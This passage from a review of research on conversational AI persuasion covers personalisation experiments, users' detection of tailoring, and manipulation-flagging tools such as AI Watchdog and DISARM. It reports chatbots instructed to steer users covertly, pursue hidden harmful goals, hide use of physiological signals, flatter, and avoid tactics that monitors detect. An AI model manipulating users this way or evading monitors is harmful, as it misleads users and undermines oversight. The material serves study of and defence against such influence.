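Private, tailored conversations could remove both ways of learning. Suppose an assistant tells an anxious buyer that a fitness tracker could detect a heart problem, and tells a bargain hunter that its price is about to rise. Neither sees the other's conversation, and if they compare what they were told, each may conclude that the assistant was answering a different question. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in politics. When only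 the sender and receiver know about a message, opponents can't challenge it, and a party can make contradictory promises to different voters.

One objection is that a chat leaves a written record that the user can show to a friend, whereas a customer may struggle to remember a salesman's exact words. A tactic can also stay the same when the words change. If an assistant appeals to fear in both conversations, the two buyers could still learn to recognise that tactic. The argument therefore depends on how much of an AI's persuasive power comes from tailoring, and whether people can see it happening.

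### A chatbot that reads the body

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot information that people didn't know they were revealing. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot, based on GPT-4 Turbo, that argued against one of their opinions.

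In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the sensor readings and instructions to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants had one conversation of each kind before they knew about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had another of each kind.

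Attitudes moved toward the chatbot's position by at least one point on a seven-point scale in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). These figures combine conversations held before and after the disclosure. Sensing added an estimated 0.57 points to the average movement (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07), so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

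The disclosure seemed to change people's opinion of the chatbot more than its influence on them. Before the disclosure, they rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Afterwards, the ratings fell and the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.33 points. The chatbot's effect on attitudes showed no clear sign of a similar fall. After the disclosure, one participant said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

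Because the disclosure always came halfway through, the lower ratings could also reflect tiredness, familiarity with the chatbot or the topics people discussed later. With only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in the effect on attitudes. The results are a reason to test whether disclosure fails to protect people from this kind of influence, but they don't show that it does.

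It is also unclear whether the chatbot persuaded people by understanding them. Its replies contained a question mark 67.9% of the time with sensing and 91.9% without, so it may have been more persuasive because it made more assertions and asked fewer questions. Researchers could check this by secretly giving the chatbot another person's readings. If it were just as persuasive, its instructions or style would explain the result better than its knowledge of the user.

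### Debating an opponent who has personal details

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that used more ordinary information. In it, 900 Americans debated subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person, and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. AI systems can also infer such traits from people's posts, likes and pictures.

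The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal details. It shows the change in the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

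An 81.2% increase in the odds would turn an even chance into about a 64% chance. Only the result in the first row is statistically significant. The details didn't detectably help the human debaters, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read them and think of a suitable argument.

The 81.2% compares an AI that had personal details with a human who didn't, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of personalisation. This is easy to miss. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites the figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data. The gain from giving GPT-4 the details is 48.7%. The original article called this gain significant (p = 0.04), but in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, and the interval runs from a 2.9% reduction in the odds to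 a 127.6% increase, so the details may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

### How much personalisation adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides far more precise estimates. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers tried three forms of personalisation. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's initial opinion and a written explanation of it. In the other two, they also used nine demographic and political details, either to train the model or to train a second model that chose among its possible replies.

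Personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no form of it added more than one point. Other changes mostly made a bigger difference:

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the messages | 0.43 |
| Choosing the most persuasive replies, leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
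| Asking for facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method is a form of post-training, the training or adjustment that follows a model's initial training on text. It helped the leading companies' models only slightly more than personalisation did, but the companies' own post-training had a much larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training, differed by 3.50 points.

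The most persuasive prompt told the model to provide facts and evidence. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion, so personalisation had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many facts, they use much the same technique on everybody. People could learn to recognise when a chatbot is giving them many statistics on one side of an issue, even if each user receives different ones. This weakens the argument about private conversations. But the reward model also shows how a company can learn faster than its users. The company can compare thousands of conversations to find out which replies change people's minds, while each user can learn only from her own.

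Personalisation may also increase persuasion by more than 0.43 points. The chatbots without personal information could still adapt to what people typed, so the experiments measured only the effect of giving chatbots extra information. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, and some of that gain may come from answering a person's particular doubts. But longer exchanges also leave room for more facts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from answering those doubts.

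A persuader who knows the user might also need less evidence to convince her, like the prosecutor who learned that a judge was lenient. The researchers told the models in these experiments to persuade people as much as possible, so the results wouldn't show how much information a chatbot could leave out and still convince someone. Personalisation could also matter more or less for actions than it does for opinions. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots changed attitudes more when people reported learning more (a correlation of 0.85 in the second experiment), but learning did not predict whether people acted.

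### Richer profiles and longer memories

Researchers may disagree about personalisation partly because they tailor messages using different kinds of information. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which involved 1,788 people in total, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched people's psychological profiles. Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage in an experiment with political messages tailored to demographic details. Their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) calls this result a possible lower bound, because they had tested one model and one kind of prompt.

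Small advantages can matter when a campaign reaches many people. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports small effects from AI-written political messages matched to personality. In a simulation based on those effects, such messages persuaded an extra 2,490 out of every 100,000 people. The simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated a message's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, so the estimate doesn't translate directly into votes.

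More recent experiments have used information closer to what an assistant might remember, with mixed results. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain read about a flood-barrier project in an imaginary city and experts' advice to set aside money for its risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. For some people, it explained its arguments using their work, studies or hobbies, and told them so. Its tone was also either neutral or warm, and the warm version used praise and emojis.

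The neutral assistant without personal references was the most persuasive. When the references were added, users' confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale, and adding warmth instead had a similar effect. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring and praise may have signalled an intent to persuade, which would fit the persuasion knowledge model. But the references also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding evidence about the barrier, which may have weakened the arguments. In all four groups, more than half of the users who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between groups.

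Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, another kept summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third remembered nothing. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, whichever version they used, and personalisation made no detectable difference to this. It also did not make people accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a final task.

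After the first session, people were less receptive to advice from the two personalised versions, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it appears to know someone too soon, but this can't fully explain the result, because the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. They acknowledge that its instructions to personalise may have put people off. Receptiveness rose in all groups over the week, fastest among people whose chatbot had a profile.

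The number of personal details people revealed also grew faster when the chatbot had a memory, although these people didn't report sharing more than others did. A chatbot that remembers may therefore learn about its users faster than they realise. This finding is tentative because the researchers didn't adjust it for the many outcomes they examined. The chatbot had no hidden goal, so the experiment can't show how well it could have used what it learned in a week to persuade anyone.

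Knowledge of the user can also make a chatbot more likely to adopt the user's views. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, gave 266 people either a written statement or a debate with a chatbot on a controversial topic. People's opinions hardly changed, while the chatbots moved substantially toward their opponents' views. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had personal information about the user. An assistant that knows a person well may therefore be more likely to agree with her than to change her mind, which again raises the problem of flattery.

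These experiments provide little evidence that a detailed profile already makes an AI extremely persuasive. They are less informative about a system with months of memory and a goal of its own. *Talk2AI (2026)* provides data for research on such systems, with more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, linked to participants' psychological profiles.

### Whether people notice tailoring

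People can learn to spot messages aimed at their personality, at least in simple cases. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, showed British women ten advertisements for beauty products and asked which ones targeted people like them. Half were designed for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and half for introverts.

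The first experiment had 284 women. Those who completed a short questionnaire about extraversion and learned how they compared with other people then classified 90% of the advertisements correctly. Women who completed an unrelated questionnaire classified 64% correctly, and guessing would give 50%. A second experiment, with 544 women, tested the parts of this exercise separately. Women who completed the extraversion questionnaire without seeing their results scored 83%. Those who only read a description of extraversion scored 72%, about the same as those who read an unrelated description (70%).

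The women therefore had to know which trait advertisers were targeting and also think about where they themselves stood on it. Like the busy customers, who needed more than a general reminder of sales tactics, they had to connect what they knew about persuasion with their own situation.

The task was much easier than spotting tailoring in a conversation. The women knew the advertisements targeted personality types and could compare slogans written for extraverts with those written for introverts. A person talking to an assistant sees only the answer written for her, and she would need to see what it tells other people to spot what it has adapted.

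People notice tailoring when a chatbot refers to them openly. Participants in both the flood-barrier and relationship experiments rated the personalised versions as more personal than the others. But tailoring can also mean choosing a different argument, which leaves no obvious sign. In the GPT-4 debates, Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between the AI debaters with and without personal details. They suspected that the details had influenced which issues GPT-4 raised. A participant could hardly have noticed this from her own debate, since GPT-4 might have used the same arguments with anyone.

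People may find a tailored message more appealing even when they know it is tailored. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured only detection, but Carrella and colleagues tested influence in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people. They chose participants with high or low openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a taste for novelty, and showed them real political ads from Facebook. Before some of the ads that matched a participant's personality, a pop-up warned that the text seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to them.

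People rated the matching advertisements as more persuasive than the others, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. The studies were large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a 5% reduction. But they measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether their political opinions changed.

The British intent disclosure may have worked better because it gave people two things to argue against: a position and a plan to change their minds. The pop-up concerned only the advertisement's style, and people can know that a style suits them without seeing anything wrong with the claims. Someone who enjoys new ideas will probably still like an advertisement full of them after learning why she was shown it.

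## Tools that help users notice and correct for influence

A notice at the start of a conversation leaves users to work out which sentences or omissions to distrust. Researchers have built tools to make this easier. Some flag suspect messages during a conversation, while others show what an assistant has inferred about its user. Games and lessons teach people about persuasion before they talk to an AI. Most of these tools help people notice influence, but few help them correct for it.

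### Alerts from a second AI

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that puts an animated dog beside the chat window. An AI model separate from the chatbot reads each exchange and looks for five kinds of manipulation: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user didn't raise, and harmful advice. When the model finds one, the dog barks and the tool shows the name of the suspected tactic, with a question meant to make the user think again.

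In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them in ten of its 28 messages, and participants made a choice after each of those ten. For example, it described one Paris hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although the warmly described hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings. Both hotels were real, and participants could look up their listings.

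The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30:

| Group | Followed steered recommendations | Flagged manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

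Only the dismissable alerts made a statistically significant difference to how often people followed the recommendations. Half of the people without the tool chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw these alerts.

The overall drop of 18 percentage points may overstate the benefit. Participants left 54 of the 300 choices at the ends of the two tasks unanswered, and the researchers counted these as resistance. If people grew tired of the alerts and skipped more of these choices, some of the drop came from impatience. This can't explain the hotel result, because that choice came early. Some of the recommendations may also have been reasonable. For flattery, for instance, the chatbot's instructions were to give a compliment and then make a suggestion, which could still be a good one.

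### Resistance without recognition

Participants could click a flag on any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Afterwards, they rated the presence of manipulative tactics on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.12 with dismissable alerts and 3.51 without the tool, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the spread of the ratings, the alerts probably raised awareness by no more than about a third of a point, if at all.

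This is a puzzle for the persuasion knowledge model, in which people cope with an influence attempt after recognising it. People here resisted influence that they didn't report noticing, while many shoppers in the book experiments noticed influence and still followed it.

The measure may be part of the explanation, because somebody who has just seen an alert has little reason to flag the same message. But that doesn't explain the awareness ratings, since people had repeatedly seen alerts that the chatbot might be manipulating them. They may have dismissed the alerts as mistaken but still become more careful, which is consistent with the model if some suspicion is automatic.

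An alert can also change a person's choice without changing what she believes about the chatbot's motives. The interruption alone may make her compare the two hotels. Or she may defer to the dog, so that the tool replaces one source of influence with another. Researchers could test these explanations by making the dog bark at random. If random alerts reduced compliance just as much, people would be reacting to the interruption or deferring to the dog.

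Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the written reply to make the alerts more effective, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions. But people who had to reply followed the recommendations more often than those who could dismiss the alert (63.0% against 53.7%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with groups this small, the effect of requiring a reply could have been anywhere from a decrease in compliance of about 1 percentage point to an increase of about 20.

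The researchers suggest that writing a reply took up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message, or led them to justify what they already wanted to do. They measured neither attention nor reasoning, so both explanations are guesses. The tool also accepted replies of any length, so some people may have typed just a word or two to get back to the task.

Alerts don't always change how people react, as Carrella and colleagues found with pop-ups about tailored advertisements. The dog's questions may have worked better because they came just before a choice and gave people something to reconsider.

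### Revealing the tactic and the goal

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a tool that flags and explains manipulative chatbot replies. After the chatbot's third reply, users see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the display. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply shows whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting the user, and the hidden goal it may serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label shows what share of the replies used such tactics.

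In a test of DISARM, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as encouraging risky financial decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a related statement was. Ratings moved toward the chatbot's position by 15.3 points out of 100 in the group without DISARM and 3.3 points in the group with it, a reduction of 78%. Given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from about 8 to 16 points, or from half of the shift to all of it. Some of the shift in both groups probably wasn't persuasion, because participants chose from the subjects they had rated lowest, and low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same thing again.

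Unlike the dog's alerts, DISARM clearly changed what people thought of the chatbot. On seven-point scales, people who had the tool trusted the chatbot's good intentions less (3.51 against 5.02 without it) and rated its advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30). This fits the persuasion knowledge model and the idea that "Sponsored" labels failed in the book experiment because they didn't explain how the chatbot was steering people. But DISARM revealed the chatbot's goal and tactics together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. As with the political notices, misreporting may also explain part of the result.

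Most people who saw the disclosures did not confront the chatbot. They showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages, disputed its claims in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Those who resisted less changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.28), though this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more. Smith and colleagues suggest that a tool could help users ask for evidence or the other side of the argument, which would help them correct for influence as well as notice it.

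The main limitation is how DISARM identified the tactics. Before writing each reply, the chatbot made a plan that included any tactic and hidden goal, and DISARM took its tags from these plans. A company with something to hide is unlikely to supply such plans. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately with each other. An AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance would predict.

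AI Watchdog's model did much better using only text, matching the script on about 80% of messages. Its task was easier because it looked for five tactics instead of 17, and the chatbot used them fairly openly. For example, the chatbot might claim a human memory by saying that it still remembered the smell of the bread.

### Seeing what the assistant has inferred

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) introduced TalkTuner, a tool that displays a chatbot's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each. Users can change an estimate and have the chatbot answer again to see how its answer changes.

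TalkTuner gets these guesses from linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate a trait from the model's internal activity. It changes a guess by altering that activity. In one test, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set its guess about the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard, most of them students or researchers. After six turns, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and was given an eight-day one after he set his status to low. A woman who got better answers by setting her gender to male said it felt as though a filter might be keeping information from her.

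This is close to what a user needs to spot tailored influence, but the study didn't measure whether anybody became harder to persuade. A later paper, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), re-examined the synthetic conversations used to train the dashboard's probes and found that a simple program could predict every trait almost as well from the wording alone. The probes may therefore be detecting the user's wording rather than a picture the model has formed of her, though the finding doesn't rule out such a picture. The Hawaii example also shows that changing the model's internal activity can change its answer, but the model may not use the same information that way when nobody alters its activity.

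*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a newer method that reads and changes what a model appears to believe about its user. The method works across several model families. Changing a model's belief about the user's intentions altered whether it refused the same request. A dashboard based on this method could show users what a model appears to believe about them beyond their demographics.

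In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how 18 people reacted to conclusions that a separate AI system drew about them from their ChatGPT histories. Participants rated 77.2% of the 215 conclusions as accurate and were mostly curious about them, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. On a five-point scale, their average comfort was 3.75 with the AI company using the conclusions and 2.58 with advertisers using them. Participants saw what an AI could infer from their chats, which may differ from what ChatGPT had inferred.

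A dashboard also helps only people who look at it. One participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) had switched on a chatbot's memory but never opened the page for managing it.

A display can even make people less guarded. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) gave people designing a chatbot a display of how flattering, toxic or empathetic it was likely to be. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, so they had something to learn from the display. It increased their trust in the chatbot but did not change how they revised its design. A company could therefore gain trust by adding a display that does little to protect its users.

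### Training people in advance

Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people a weakened example of a manipulative tactic and explains what is wrong with it, so that they can resist the tactic later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching people about AI this way, by letting them experience its failures instead of only describing them. It cites a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos on tactics such as scapegoating.

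Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people better at telling true headlines from false ones or just more suspicious. Suppose a woman believes eight out of ten true headlines and five out of ten false ones. If she still believes eight true headlines after training but only three false ones, she has become better at telling them apart. If she instead believes six true headlines and three false ones, she is about as good at telling them apart as before, but more sceptical of both kinds. In an experiment that tested her only on false headlines, both results would look equally successful.

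This dispute centres on *Bad News*, a game in which players produce misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a reanalysis of five inoculation experiments by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that the training made people more inclined to call posts false but no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News* also reports its own experiment, which gave a similar result. One of the original reports on the five experiments had left out participants' ratings of true posts.

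*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical in general. Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that supporters of inoculation carried out this analysis using their own experiments.

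Another meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, covered 42 studies. Inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20. General distrust can't explain why real information became more credible, so some inoculation probably improves judgment, even if *Bad News* mainly makes people suspicious.

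Conversations are harder to study than headlines because one message can contain both useful advice and an attempt to steer the user. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had some of their 274 participants act as a language model in training. This group predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that would earn a reward, which showed them how a model can learn to persuade. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then chatted with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without naming a cause, or recommended a hotel.

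The training lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, so a 50% chance of being persuaded would fall to about 37%. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 1% to 66%, so the true effect could be negligible. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the effect looks more like general resistance than better judgment.

Fan and colleagues see a sign of discernment in the amounts people paid. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This evidence is weak because the training also affected who agreed to pay, so the people who paid in each group may have differed to begin with.

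### False alarms and alert fatigue

Neither AI Watchdog nor DISARM was tested with an honest chatbot, so the experiments can't show how much good advice users of these tools would reject. Users lose out when they wrongly suspect an honest adviser, as the tracker calculations showed. A better test would give people either an honest assistant or one that steers them, with or without the tool, and measure how often they followed good and bad recommendations. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings weaken beneficial persuasion.

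AI Watchdog's error rates suggest that the cost could be large. People in the group with dismissable alerts saw an average of about 13 alerts in 28 messages, and about four of these were false alarms. The tool caught 87% of the manipulative messages but also reacted to about 23% of the ordinary ones. (Human coders found manipulation in only about 2% of the ordinary messages they checked, so most of these alerts were real mistakes.)

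False alarms would be a much bigger problem if manipulation were rare. Suppose one message in 100 is manipulative and the error rates stay the same. In 1,000 messages, the tool would give about nine correct alerts and 224 false ones, so 4% of its alerts would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of ordinary messages.

People who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore the dog. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research showing that people get used to repeated warnings and disregard more of them when they interrupt a task. People get used to warnings more slowly when their appearance varies. The dog looks the same every time it barks so that people learn what it means, but the question that comes with it changes. The experiment lasted only 30 to 40 minutes, too short to show whether the alerts would still work after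 a month.

Smith and colleagues faced a similar problem when they designed DISARM. The 12 people they interviewed about an early version thought repeated warnings could be burdensome and rarely used a panel that kept a detailed list of tactics on the screen. The researchers removed the panel, kept a single compulsory notice, and let users open further explanations when they wanted them. This causes less fatigue, but users may miss the explanation of an important message.

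### Whether the monitor can be trusted

A monitor can steer people away from good hotels as well as bad ones. The company behind it could make it react more often when an assistant recommends a competitor's products, and users who defer to it might not notice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their tool adds a second layer of persuasion and call for independent audits of both monitors and chatbots.

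A monitor also has to read every message. In a survey the researchers cite, 82% of people considered their conversations with chatbots sensitive or highly sensitive. In the researchers' own experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations and reported less manipulation. A company that collected conversations through a monitor might therefore learn which users are easiest to influence. The researchers argue that the monitor should run on the user's device, although they ran theirs on a server for the experiment.

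However, an independent monitor has a harder time detecting manipulation. DISARM worked well because it could read the chatbot's plans, which requires the chatbot operator's cooperation. An independent monitor has access only to the conversation, so it can identify flattery but may be unable to tell that the assistant left out a cheaper loan. A company could also instruct its assistant to avoid the tactics that monitors look for, as the researchers in the book experiment told one chatbot to avoid suspicion. Auditors with access to the assistant's instructions could look for such orders, while a monitor on the user's device could check whether the conversations match what the company told the auditors.
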